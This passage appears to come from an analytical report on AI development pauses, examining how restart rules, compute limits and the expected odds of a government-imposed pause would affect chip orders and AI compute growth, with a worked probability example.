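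The size of the jump after a pause depends on the rules for restarting. A government could require companies to increase the size of their models in steps, with tests at each step. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on the compute used for AI research and development, which would let companies use new chips to serve customers but not to make up for lost time in research. Anthropic's present delay raises only a small version of the problem, because six weeks adds about 15% to the world's AI compute at the spring 2026 growth rate.

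A long pause might also lead companies to build less, which would leave fewer chips available when it ended. Total orders kept rising through the short pauses of 2026. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew by $111 billion between the end of July and 25 October, a period that includes both of OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI might have ordered more without them, but a delay of a few weeks gives a company little reason to cancel a building due in 2028. Anthropic also has to pay for most of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses it.

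Expecting a long pause could reduce orders even if the pause never came. In the earlier example, a company gave its milestone a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and needed at least 27% to justify ordering ten gigawatts. If it also saw a 40% chance of a government-imposed pause that would cut the 35% to 10%, its overall chance would be 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10%, or 25%, and it should not place the order. If the government then decided against a pause, the company would still lack those ten gigawatts at the start of 2029, which alone might delay the milestone.
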